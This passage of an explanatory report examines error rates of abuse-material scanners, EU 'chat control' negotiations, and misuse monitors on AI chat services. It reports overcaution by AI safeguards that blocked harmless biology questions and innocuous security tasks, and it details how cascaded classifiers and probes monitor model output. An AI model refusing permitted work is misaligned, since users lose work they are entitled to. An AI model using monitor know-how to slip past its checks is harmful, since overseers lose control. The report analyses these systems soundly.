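Wei and colleagues also applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities, where it needed 15% to 42% fewer labels. Estimated recall ranged from 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum. These estimates are upper limits, because the researchers could not see most of the removed comments and counted every removal as correct. The legal advice forum's moderators also remove many off-topic comments, which probably inflates its estimate.

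The method makes reporting practical for common violations. But even in the legal forum, 1.5% of the visible comments were personal attacks, which is more than 5,000 times Microsoft's base rate for CSAM. If 37 million labels were needed, a 42% saving would still leave more than 21 million to collect.

### What companies' error figures measure

The European Commission's 2025 report includes a table of errors from five companies that voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse. Each company chose its own method of calculation.

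| Company | Error figure for 2024 | How the company calculated it | Closest standard measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm, divided by all hash matches | One minus precision |
| Yubo | 13% | Flags for new CSAM or grooming on which moderators took no action, divided by all such flags | One minus precision |
| Meta | 0.12% (about 1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after appeal, divided by all items Meta acted on | None |
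| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | Account actions reversed, divided by appeals | Overturn rate |
| Microsoft | None | Too little data | None |

None of these figures is a false-positive rate, which is the number of false flags divided by the number of harmless items scanned. Google knows its number of false flags but did not report how much it scanned. Microsoft reported how much it scanned and that it had reversed its decisions about 34 items, but not how many of its flags were false. If all 34 came from its worldwide scan in 2024, they would equal 0.13% of the 26,000 items it identified as CSAM and about 1 in 280 million of the items it scanned.

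Google's and Yubo's figures are the most useful because they come from reviewing flags. Google's is based on only ten errors, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1%. LinkedIn's 0% is meaningless because zero divided by zero is undefined. The table contains no recall estimates.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, based its figure on appeals. In 2024 users appealed its actions on about 76,900 items, and it restored about 1,800 of them, an overturn rate of 2.3%. Dividing 1,800 by all 1.5 million items Meta acted on gives the 0.12% in the table. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call this a false-positive rate, but it is only the share of its actions that Meta reversed on appeal. It counts a wrong action as correct if the appeal failed or if the user never appealed, and users did not appeal about 95% of the actions.

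The estimated number of errors depends on what share of wrongly penalized users appealed. If they appealed at the same rate as everyone else, and Meta decided every appeal correctly, about 35,000 of its actions were wrong, or 2.3%. If half of the wrongly penalized users appealed, 3,600 were wrong, or 0.24%. If Meta also refused half of the valid appeals, both estimates double. The lower estimate may be closer, because people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal, but the published counts don't show how many of them did.

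Reviewing a random sample of actions a second time, whether or not anyone had appealed them, would give a much better estimate of the error rate. If 1% of the actions were wrong, the estimate from 2,000 reviews would usually be within half a percentage point of the true rate.

An overturn rate can also differ greatly from the detector's error rate. Yubo's moderators took no action on 13% of flags in 2024, but none of the 31 appeals against its suspensions succeeded. At Google, reviewers rejected 0.54% of hash matches, but nearly 9% of appeals against account suspensions succeeded (19 of 216). A company can lower its overturn rate by refusing more appeals. The European Commission drew no conclusions from the appeal figures because the companies gave too little information about the scope of the appeals and the reasons for reinstatement.

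### Whether tests can establish error rates for new material

Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, argues that European lawmakers have confused two separate questions. The first is who is scanned, which determines the base rate. Better models or more reviewers can reduce the resulting false alarms. The second is whether the detector looks for known or new material. Testers can check hash matching against a list of confirmed files, but they have no such list for new material. Wilde concludes that no one can establish a classifier's accuracy on new material beforehand, "even in principle".

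Wilde supports this with a statistical result that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing. A sample can show roughly how likely the next observation is to belong to a category that hasn't appeared in it. If 30 of 1,000 captured butterflies are each the only one of their species in the sample, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about 3%. But the sample cannot show what that species looks like. The estimate also assumes that the population stays the same, whereas offenders change their behavior to avoid detection.

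The proposed EU regulation requires detection technology to be "sufficiently reliable" for both known and new material, and provides for regular tests on representative samples. Wilde objects that nobody can assemble a representative sample of unidentified material. She also cites classifiers that German prosecutors tested on seized files. These classifiers had false-positive rates of 5% to 7% and flagged even pictures of flowers. The prosecutors had tuned these research systems to miss as little as possible, so the figures do not predict how a classifier with a stricter threshold would perform on private messages.

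Her criticism also applies to hash matching, where the industry often quotes a rate of one false positive in a trillion without a published method. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, traces this figure to a study by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for abuse reports. He suspects it mixes test results with mathematical assumptions. His own experiments used sets of 2,000 and 160,000 images, which he calls minimal compared with practical use. By the rule of three, confirming the figure would take 3 trillion harmless images. Apple's figure of one in a trillion was instead the yearly risk for a whole account.

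It is also unclear whether the trillion refers to images or to comparisons between two images. NCMEC has shared over nine million hashes, according to Wilde. If software compared every image with nine million hashes and made one error per trillion comparisons, about 1 harmless image in 110,000 would match a hash. On Microsoft's traffic that would mean about 86,000 false matches, more than three times the number of items Microsoft identified as CSAM, so the per-comparison reading cannot describe Microsoft's system.

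Long use of a detection tool does not reveal its error rate unless someone measures and publishes it. In *Separating fact from fiction*, written for the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that works to remove CSAM from the internet, Sexton (2026) defends scanning on the grounds that detection tools are "neither new nor experimental". That is a fair description of hash matching, but it does not establish how often the tools make mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that such data are missing for child-safety tools, and that organizations routinely abandon the tools because they cannot evaluate how well they work.

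Wilde's argument is too strong about false alarms. Reviewers can recognize abuse in many new pictures without a list, so they can label a classifier's flags afterward. Thorn reports that its classifiers flagged more than 3.84 million files of potential new CSAM for further review in 2025. A company could run a classifier for a trial period without penalizing anyone, have reviewers label a random sample of the flags, and calculate the classifier's precision and false-positive rate. The company would have to start scanning to learn these rates, but it would know them before it imposed any penalties. The trial would intrude on private messages, so the law would have to permit it.

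Testers can also learn something about recall in advance by training a classifier only on files catalogued before a certain date, then testing it on files that investigators first found later. The test measures how well the classifier recognizes material that is new to it, but leaves out whatever investigators never found.

A random sample of unflagged traffic would include such material, so a representative sample is possible in principle, but it would have to be so large that Wilde is right about recall for practical purposes. Suppose a detector had correctly flagged 26,000 items on Microsoft's traffic, and reviewers then checked a million unflagged items and found no abuse. By the rule of three, up to 3 in a million unflagged items could still be harmful, or about 29,000 missed items, so the detector's recall could be anywhere from 47% to 100%. To estimate a miss rate of 1 in 3.7 million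 with a relative standard error of 10%, reviewers would have to open about 370 million private files, nearly all of them innocent.

Sampling has other limits too. Last month's traffic may not resemble next month's, and a sample of labeled pictures inherits the reviewers' mistakes.

Wilde would allow an order to use a classifier for new material only if someone had first registered a plan for validating it. The plan would state who would determine the true labels and how, what the baseline would be, and when the tests would take place. For hash matching, she would require regular published results on unfiltered traffic. A registered plan could commit a company to reporting the number of items scanned and the results of a random review of flags, which together give the two rates that the Commission's table lacks for new material. For recall, the company could commit only to reporting a range,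 whose width would depend on how many unflagged private files the law allows reviewers to open.

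## Scanning for child abuse material and the burden on police

A flag for child sexual abuse can pass through four organizations before it leads to a criminal charge. The company that runs the detector sends a report to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse. US law requires American companies to report the CSAM they find but does not require them to look for it. NCMEC forwards the report to the country it seems to concern. The police there check whether it points to a crime, and a prosecutor decides whether to investigate a particular person.

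### What reviewers at the platform see

All five companies in the European Commission's 2025 report told the Commission that people check their hash matches. The Commission calls this an audit, which may mean that analysts open only some of the files. Google also reported that its staff systematically reviewed possible new CSAM in 2023 before sending it to NCMEC.

How much a reviewer can correct depends on what the detector was looking for.

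| | Known material | New material | Grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector does | Compares a file's fingerprint with a list | Scores an image or video | Scores a conversation |
| What the reviewer must decide | Whether the file is the listed one and belongs on the list | Whether the person is a child and the scene shows abuse | Whether one person is a child and the other has a sexual purpose |
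| Typical false alarm | An innocent picture with a similar fingerprint | A family photograph or a young-looking adult | Flirting between people of the same age |
| What a correct report may reveal | Someone who keeps or shares old images | Current abuse of a child whom nobody has identified | Abuse that someone can still prevent |

Grooming detectors rate a conversation on several characteristics and combine the ratings into a probability that it is grooming. Conversations that score above the company's threshold go to a moderator, who often cannot tell from the text how old the two people are.

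The last two rows of the table explain much of the political dispute. Reports of new material and grooming are the most likely to stop current abuse, but they come from the detectors that make the most mistakes. A hash match can also lead police to someone who is abusing a child, if they search that person's home and devices.

### What NCMEC forwards

NCMEC received 35.9 million reports worldwide in 2023 and 19.9 million in 2024. Even the 2024 total averages about 54,000 a day, so its staff can hardly examine every file at length. Reports concerning the EU fell from 1.34 million to 951,000 over the same period.

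NCMEC attributes part of the worldwide fall to end-to-end encryption, which prevents a messaging company from reading what its users send. The European figures fit this explanation, since reports from chat, messaging and email services fell from 832,000 to 344,000 while reports from social media and gaming platforms rose.

The content of the reports is also changing. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of files in reports about the EU fell from 5.2 million to 2.7 million, while grooming reports rose from 7,700 to 106,000. These counts do not separate grooming found by detectors from grooming reported by users, so they do not measure the growth of automated detection. Worldwide, reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. A newly generated image will not be on any hash list, and the police may have to find out whether the child in it exists.

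A few companies account for much of the police workload. Czechia received reports from 57 services in 2024, but three services owned by Meta (Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp) sent 75% of the reports. If Meta changes a threshold or encrypts a service, the number of cases Czech police receive can change greatly even if the amount of crime stays the same.

Reports can also go to the wrong country or to one that can do little with them. NCMEC counted 6,618 reports concerning Latvia in 2024, while Latvia counted 30 because it includes only those that led to criminal proceedings. Latvia also noted that only some of the reports contain any sign of a link to the country. Romania said its figures cover material on the servers of Romanian hosting companies, most of whose customers live elsewhere.

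### How police sort the reports

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, or about 560 a day. Of these, 106,353 (52%) were criminally relevant under German law, according to the interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2025). In 2023, 89,336 were relevant according to a parliamentary paper (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), just under half of that year's 180,287 reports. BKA staff check the reports for investigative leads and pass what they find to the responsible police force.

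Far fewer cases reach the local police. Heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that, according to BKA president Holger Münch, his office forwarded cases to the German states' authorities about 16,000 times, which is 15% of the relevant reports and 8% of all reports. Part of the gap probably comes from combining several reports about one user into a single case, which Sweden gives as one reason why its police open fewer cases than they receive reports. Münch's figures do not show how many relevant reports the BKA dropped for lack of a suspect, but he said that suspects are currently identified from 75% of leads. He expected this to rise to 95% if internet providers had to store their customers' IP addresses for three months.

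In other countries, too, only a fraction of reports lead to cases. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, or roughly one for every five reports, compared with one for every three in 2022. Danish police opened slightly fewer cases in 2024 even though they received 44% more reports, which could mean that the additional reports were weaker or that the police had no time for them.

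The clearest evidence that some reports wait for years comes from Sweden, where police ran a national operation in 2023 to work through all the NCMEC reports they had given no priority, some of them from 2018. A report of current abuse loses much of its value in five years, so wrongly giving it no priority can do as much harm as failing to detect the material.

Sorting is easiest for known material. The BKA has its own hash database of abuse images, so its officers do not need to look at every file again. A person must still view new files and altered copies whose hashes differ too much from the original's. Münch hopes that AI will help with the altered copies and wants new legal powers to use it.

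German police recorded 41,677 cases involving child abuse material and 11,515 involving sexual material of adolescents in 2025, according to *PKS Laendertabelle 2025*, a table from the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse (UBSKM). Cases involving child abuse material fell by 3% from 2024, while those involving adolescents rose by 20%. In *KI treibt Jugendporno-Fallzahlen auf Rekordhöhe*, Patzig (2026) links that rise to AI. These figures cover police cases from every source, so they can't be used as a count of NCMEC reports. The BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 of these reports a month in June 2026, according to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026). The monthly average in 2024 was about 17,000.

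### Why an irrelevant report may not be a detector error

In the German figures, 48% of reports (99,375) were not criminally relevant, but the ministry does not say why. A detector's mistake is only one of several possible reasons, so 48% is not necessarily the false-alarm rate.

NCMEC's reports follow American law and the companies' own rules, and Sweden notes that some of the reports it receives do not describe crimes under Swedish law. German law treats material showing children under 14 differently from material showing adolescents, and it permits some pictures that adolescents make with each other's consent for private use. A detector that flags such a picture of a 16-year-old may be working as the company designed it to.

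A report may also arrive without the file or with only a fragment of a conversation, and an officer may then be unable to establish that a crime took place, even when one did. Other reports concern lawful pictures of real children, such as a bath photograph or one that a father took for his son's doctor.

Changes in the law can change which reports are relevant. In 2021 Germany tightened its rules so far that a parent committed a serious crime by forwarding an illegal picture from a child's chat group to warn a teacher. Parliament reduced the penalties in 2024, but possession in such cases remains an offense. Sending the same file could therefore be a serious crime, a lesser one or no crime, depending on the year and the country.

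Even when a report is criminally relevant, the person reported may not be an abuser. According to heise online, 40% of German suspects in cases of child and youth pornography are minors. The ministry says many of them pass on pictures without realizing this may be a crime.

Irrelevant reports take up police time whatever their cause. If each took an officer five minutes, those received in 2024 would have required about 8,300 hours, or roughly five full-time jobs. A better detector could save only the time spent on reports caused by detection errors.

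### Hijacked accounts in North Rhine-Westphalia

A report can correctly identify abuse material but implicate an innocent person. In 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because they concluded that the people reported to them had done nothing wrong. Attackers had taken over accounts on several social media platforms and used them to post abuse material. Wilde cites this figure from Markus Hartmann, who runs ZAC NRW, the statewide office for prosecuting cybercrime.

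The detectors correctly flagged these files, which did contain abuse material. A company reviewer who opened one would have confirmed the flag, and a police officer would have found it criminally relevant. Only evidence about who controlled the account, such as a login from an unfamiliar device, could clear its owner. The detectors' precision in these cases was 100% if measured as the share of flagged files that contained abuse material, but zero if measured as the share of flagged account holders who were responsible for it.

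A prosecutor had to read each of the referrals before dropping it. ZAC NRW has 13 prosecutors for this work, and in 2025 they completed about 11,600 investigations against identified suspects and 3,200 against unidentified ones. That is more than 1,100 each, or about five per working day. The 2,300 referrals equal about a year's cases for two prosecutors, although dismissing a referral presumably takes less time than completing an investigation.

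The prosecutors' decision spared the account owners a criminal investigation, but it does not oblige a platform to restore an account it has already closed.

### Children identified and offenders convicted

The European Commission asked the member states how many children they had identified and how many offenders they had convicted as a result of voluntary scanning. The replies add up to 22,473 children in 2024, but this total provides very little information about scanning.

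Germany alone accounts for 19,344 of them, or 86%. That number includes all 18,085 children and 1,259 adolescents whom German police recorded as victims of sexual abuse that year, regardless of how each case was discovered. Most known abuse takes place in the child's immediate surroundings, and many of these cases had nothing to do with the internet. The Standard's *AI playing a growing role in child sexual abuse, German report warns* (2026) reports that the same statistic rose to 20,051 in 2025, but the increase is also a poor measure of what scanning achieved.

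The other countries reported 3,129 children, but they did not all count the same thing. Cyprus counted the victims in all its child sexual exploitation cases. Belgium, Spain, Portugal and Romania supplied no figures for 2024.

Austria's count of identified children is one of the few that can clearly be attributed to scanning and reporting. Austria received 18,276 NCMEC reports in 2024 and identified six children through them, down from 13 the year before. Sweden received 23,834 reports in 2024 and counted 118 identified children, some of them from chat logs. That is about one child for every 3,000 reports in Austria and one for every 200 in Sweden. The gap probably reflects how the two countries count and investigate more than how well the detectors work.

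Convictions are even harder to trace to a report. Germany gave a figure of 1,779 convictions for 2023, taken from the website of its national statistics office. Only Sweden and Estonia confirmed that their figures include only convictions that began with NCMEC reports. Sweden had 123 in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. The fall may not reflect a real decline, because Sweden counts only final judgments and recent cases may still be before the courts.

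The Commission concluded that nobody could calculate an EU total for either measure, but it inferred that voluntary reporting had helped to identify "a significant number of victims". The Austrian and Swedish figures support the weaker claim that reports lead police to some children every year. None of the national figures show how many of these children police would have found without the reports, or whether hash matching, a classifier or a user's complaint produced each report.

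Scanning can have value despite a low yield. At five minutes a report, Austria's police would have spent about 250 hours sorting reports for each child they identified in 2024, and few people would call that too much. But the calculation leaves out the investigations that follow and the privacy of everyone whose messages the companies scanned. It also leaves out benefits that the statistics do not record, such as the removal of images that harm victims by continuing to circulate.

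In its reply, Romania said it had identified no Romanian victims because most of the material was already known internationally. Hash matching is a good way to find people who possess known files, but Romania's explanation suggests that it adds less to the search for victims, because police somewhere have often already looked for the child in the picture.

### The dispute over general scanning

General scanning means searching all users' messages without prior suspicion. In September 2025, about 500 researchers signed an open letter against the EU's plans for it. They wrote that the best current detectors "would yield unacceptably high false positive and false negative rates" at the scale of hundreds of millions of users, according to TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors*. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* reports that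 they said this of both known and new abuse material, and warned that small changes to an image can defeat a detector.

By December 1, 2026, a further letter had 594 signatures. Its signatories argue that an error rate of only a few percentage points would expose the data of millions of citizens to the authorities, according to *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (The Brussels Times, 2026). They call perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed" and expect attackers to cause false matches against innocent users.

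The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection organization, argues that companies have matched known images effectively for years, and that the method protects privacy because it recognizes only files on a list. On this view, if critics were right to predict a flood of false alarms, it would already have happened.

For known material, the child-protection organizations are more convincing about false alarms. An error rate of 1% on Microsoft's traffic would have produced 96 million false flags in 2024, but the company identified only 26,000 items as CSAM. Nothing in the published figures suggests errors on the scale the researchers describe. The researchers' other two objections are stronger. Someone who alters a picture enough can evade a hash match, so a low rate of false alarms does not show that scanning catches most offenders who try to avoid it. Years of operation with ordinary users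 also do not show how a system would perform if attackers tried to incriminate people. The attackers in North Rhine-Westphalia did not need to fool a detector, because they could incriminate someone by posting real abuse material from that person's stolen account.

The record of hash matching is not evidence of how accurately classifiers detect new material, because they perform a different task. An error rate of a few percentage points is realistic for some classifiers, such as the ones the German prosecutors tested on seized files. Even the much better classifier in the Microsoft example would produce 9.6 million false flags a year, about half the number of reports that NCMEC received worldwide in 2024. These false flags would reach the police only if Microsoft forwarded them unreviewed. A company can keep most of them from the police by using a strict threshold and human review, but its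 reviewers will still open innocent people's private pictures, and the classifier will miss more abuse at the stricter threshold.

The researchers' warning applies most strongly to grooming. The European Commission cites a review of published studies in which machine learning detected grooming with up to 92% accuracy. If a detector correctly classified 92% of grooming conversations and 92% of harmless ones, and one conversation in 10,000 were grooming, only about one flag in 870 would be correct. However, moderators at Yubo, a social app for young people, confirmed 87% of the grooming flags they received. Yubo's detector must have a false-positive rate much lower than 8%, or grooming must be much more common there than in this example. Yubo's result shows that grooming detection can be workable on one service, but it gives no reason to expect the same precision on a general messaging or email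 service, where most users are adults talking to other adults.

The two sides also disagree about whose messages companies should scan. The researchers support the European Parliament's position that companies should search only the messages of suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. This would greatly raise the base rate and reduce false alarms. But many suspects now first come to the attention of the police through a scan. If companies scan only existing suspects, investigators will depend on victims, witnesses, undercover work and public posts for the first lead, and some offenders whom hash matching now catches will escape. The number is unknown because the national statistics do not link convictions to the detection method.

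### EU law in December 2026

EU law generally protects the confidentiality of private messages, so companies need an exception before they may scan them. A temporary exception from 2021 expired on April 3, 2026. Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026) warned that online services in the EU would no longer be able to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their platforms. More than 245 organizations had signed a letter on the subject.

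The warning was overstated, since the exception covered only messaging and email services, and Meister reports that its expiry did not affect the number of reports reaching the BKA. The unchanged number does not prove that the exception was useless, because almost two-thirds of the reports about the EU in 2024 came from other kinds of service, and some messaging companies may have continued to scan without it.

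The EU restored voluntary scanning by companies in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which applies until April 3, 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal, remain exempt.

The Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, have been negotiating permanent rules since December 9, 2025 (Council of the EU, 2026). By the end of September 2026 they had agreed on the tasks of a new EU center against child sexual abuse, but not on the scanning of private messages.

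Rudl (2026) describes the two positions in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. The Council wants to make voluntary scanning permanent and opposes any power to order a company to scan. The Parliament wants to allow such orders if they are as targeted as possible, and would limit voluntary scanning to known material in the new center's database. One compromise would allow scanning of "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, of individual users. These options differ greatly in their base rates. A large section of a messaging service may contain hardly more abuse material per message than the whole service, whereas a well-founded suspicion against one person can raise the probability that their messages contain such material by several orders of magnitude.

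The member states also disagree about what companies may look for. At least nine want voluntary scanning to cover known material, new material and grooming, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable cited in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Several others support scanning for known and new material, and some would allow it only for known material. France and Hungary call grooming a red line.

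The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted messages out of the law, but this may be in dispute again. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a document leaked on December 1 shows Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, has proposed dropping the explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that this would let companies check messages on users' own devices before encryption. It wants searches limited to named suspects and known material, and allowed only on concrete suspicion and with a judge's order.

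The member states' ambassadors met on December 2, and the next three-way talks are due on December 8, 2026. Important points remain unresolved. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council was considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiating team. If the talks fail, the temporary regulation will stay in force until April 2028.

The Swedish blogger and scanning opponent Alexandersson (2026) notes in *Chat Control 2* that from February 1, 2027, companies that scan under the regulation must publish their error rates and their numbers of hits and false positives. The Commission's evaluation is due in February 2028, two months before the regulation expires. Under the previous rules, the Commission issued a standard reporting form in November 2024, but the companies did not use it for their 2024 figures because, they argued, it had come too late.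 Unless they use a common form this time, the Commission will again be unable to compare their error rates.

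## Misuse monitors on AI chat services

On an AI chat service, the company's own model writes the replies, so a misuse monitor can prevent some harm by withholding an answer. This harms an innocent user much less than a report to the police would. The largest services do both, and the two responses require very different error rates.

### From a cheap check to a costly one

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a monitor that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It judges each answer together with the question, since an answer may look harmless on its own. The check has two stages:

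1. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. A probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the model computes anyway for each token, meaning a word or part of a word.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier adapted from a small Claude model examines the exchange. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses if the result is too high.

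The probe must score each token while the model is still writing the answer, and every score is another chance for a false alarm that blocks the rest. The probe therefore averages its scores over neighboring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to stop a harmless answer.

The first stage can have many false alarms because the exchanges it flags only go on to the second stage. In an earlier version, which used a small classifier instead of the probe, the researchers set the first stage's threshold to catch the vast majority of harmful examples from their own tests. They set the second stage's threshold to flag 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

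Other companies use similar cascades. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage for biology is a fast classifier that determines only whether the content relates to biology. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe for Google's models that has two thresholds. Requests that score between the thresholds go to a more expensive language model, so the operator controls the cost by moving the thresholds closer together or further apart.

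### How the first stage sets the cost of the second

If the first check costs a per exchange, the second costs b, and the first stage flags a share e of all traffic, then:

average cost per exchange = a + eb

In the earlier version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and flagged about 10% of traffic. If each second-stage check takes one unit of compute, a million exchanges take 333,000 units in the first stage and 100,000 in the second. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Running the second classifier on every exchange would take a million units.

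The probe takes very little computation. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. It flags about 5.5% of traffic, so a million exchanges use roughly 55,000 units, an eighth of the earlier total.

Because the first stage uses so little compute, total compute depends almost entirely on the flag rate. If the probe flagged 11% of traffic, the total would double. In the earlier version, doubling the flag rate from 10% to 20% would have raised the total by only 23%.

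The probe flags about 55,000 of every million queries, and the second stage clears about 99% of those, so the complete system refuses about 500. Having people do this sorting would be too expensive. At one minute each, the 55,000 flagged exchanges would take more than 900 hours to read, while the 500 refused ones would take about eight.

### Refusal rates on live traffic

The figure of 500 per million, or 0.05% of queries, comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a monitor scores live traffic without deciding what users receive. Cunningham and colleagues contrast that rate with the 0.38% of queries that Anthropic's original system refused. Their comparison of four later systems shows less steady improvement.

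| System | Relative computing cost | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two-stage cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system refuses more queries than the two before it but costs a fraction as much. The systems did not all guard the same model, so differences in traffic may explain part of the gap.

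A refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it only approximates the false-positive rate. For weapons of mass destruction, the two are probably close. If one query in 100,000 were harmful and the monitor caught them all, only 10 of the 500 refusals in a million queries would be correct, a precision of 2%. That may be acceptable when the penalty is a missing answer and the danger is a biological weapon, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

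Error rates also depend heavily on who is asking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's original system, reports false positives on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic exam for language models, and on 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science exam. A working chemist's experience may be closer to the second figure than to the average for all users. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives while blocking attacks equally well, so some of the errors came from the classifier's limited ability in chemistry.

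### Biology and cybersecurity

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When a classifier fired, the user received an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a notice of the switch. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

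This rate is about a hundred times 0.05%, but the two aren't directly comparable because their denominators differ and the classifiers cover many more subjects. A session can contain many queries. If each session had 20 queries, and each query had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 4.9% of sessions would include a fallback.

The fallbacks were also spread unevenly across subjects, which the average does not show. Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, as it later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In a small outside test by seconds0, the safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, or 36%. They blocked every high-school biology question and none in mathematics or philosophy, so the overall rate depended on the mix of subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai,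 reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%.

Security researchers had similar complaints. In SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM reports that the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. These anecdotes are not enough to estimate an error rate, but they show which users were wrongly refused.

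Anthropic argued in its defense that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, whereas a fallback still gives the user an answer. The formula for setting thresholds justifies flagging requests that are almost certainly harmless when a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm. Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it blocks on purpose a "safety margin".

This margin makes the published improvements harder to interpret. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a rewritten classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, a figure that covers both correct and mistaken fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, gives the same 85% as the reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which covers only mistaken ones. Neither report gives a starting rate. If the launch classifier had blocked 90% of harmless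 biology questions, an 85% reduction would still leave 13.5% of them blocked.

The announcement promises about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. Such a change can cut false positives without making the classifier any better at telling requests apart. Anthropic's system card for the new version defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which appears to exclude the safety margin. It also acknowledges that the safeguards still fire more often than those on Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Professionals who work in the blocked areas can apply to verified-access programs.

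### Child abuse material

AI companies also scan what users upload, and here a confirmed flag leads to a report. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them (84%) and a classifier for new material for 2,018 (13%). Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or imminent danger to a child, and the remaining 254 are unexplained. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same period, so these reports are a small part of its enforcement.

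The counts do not show how often the classifier was wrong. If each report came from one flag and reviewers confirmed half of the flags, they would have opened about 2,000 harmless files to find the 2,018. If they confirmed one in ten, they would have opened about 18,000 harmless files.

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the same six months, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. The two services differ in size and in what people use them for, and OpenAI reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). The higher count therefore does not mean that OpenAI's detectors are better or its users worse.

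OpenAI combines hash matching with Thorn's classifier for new material, and people review content only after a classifier has flagged it. OpenAI also notes that US law forbids testing AI models with CSAM, even simulated material, which makes errors harder to measure. In November 2026 the company released a new detection tool. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents the tool together with measures that interrupt harmful behavior and direct people to help.

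### Conversations about suicide

Monitors for suicide risk look for content that is far more common than abuse material but still rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 150,000 per 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, the shares are 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages.

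OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change these estimates considerably. Suppose the true share is 0.15% of users, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else each week. Among 100 million users, it would flag 135,000 people correctly and about 100,000 by mistake. Precision would be 57%, and the measured share would be 0.23%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, precision would fall to 12% and the measured share would rise to 1.13%, more than seven times the true share.

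OpenAI compares detecting rare harmful content to testing for a rare disease, and accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. Its systems still miss some cases. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says that most failures to block harmful content happened because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. Experts also do not always supply a clear standard to train on. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and judging a stranger's state of mind from text is probably no easier than rating answers.

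A low threshold makes sense when the response is a gentler answer and a crisis line number, because these do very little harm to someone who didn't need them. OpenAI reserves stronger steps for fewer cases. It may notify the parents of a teenager with a linked account, but only after its systems and human reviewers have found possible signs of acute distress.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

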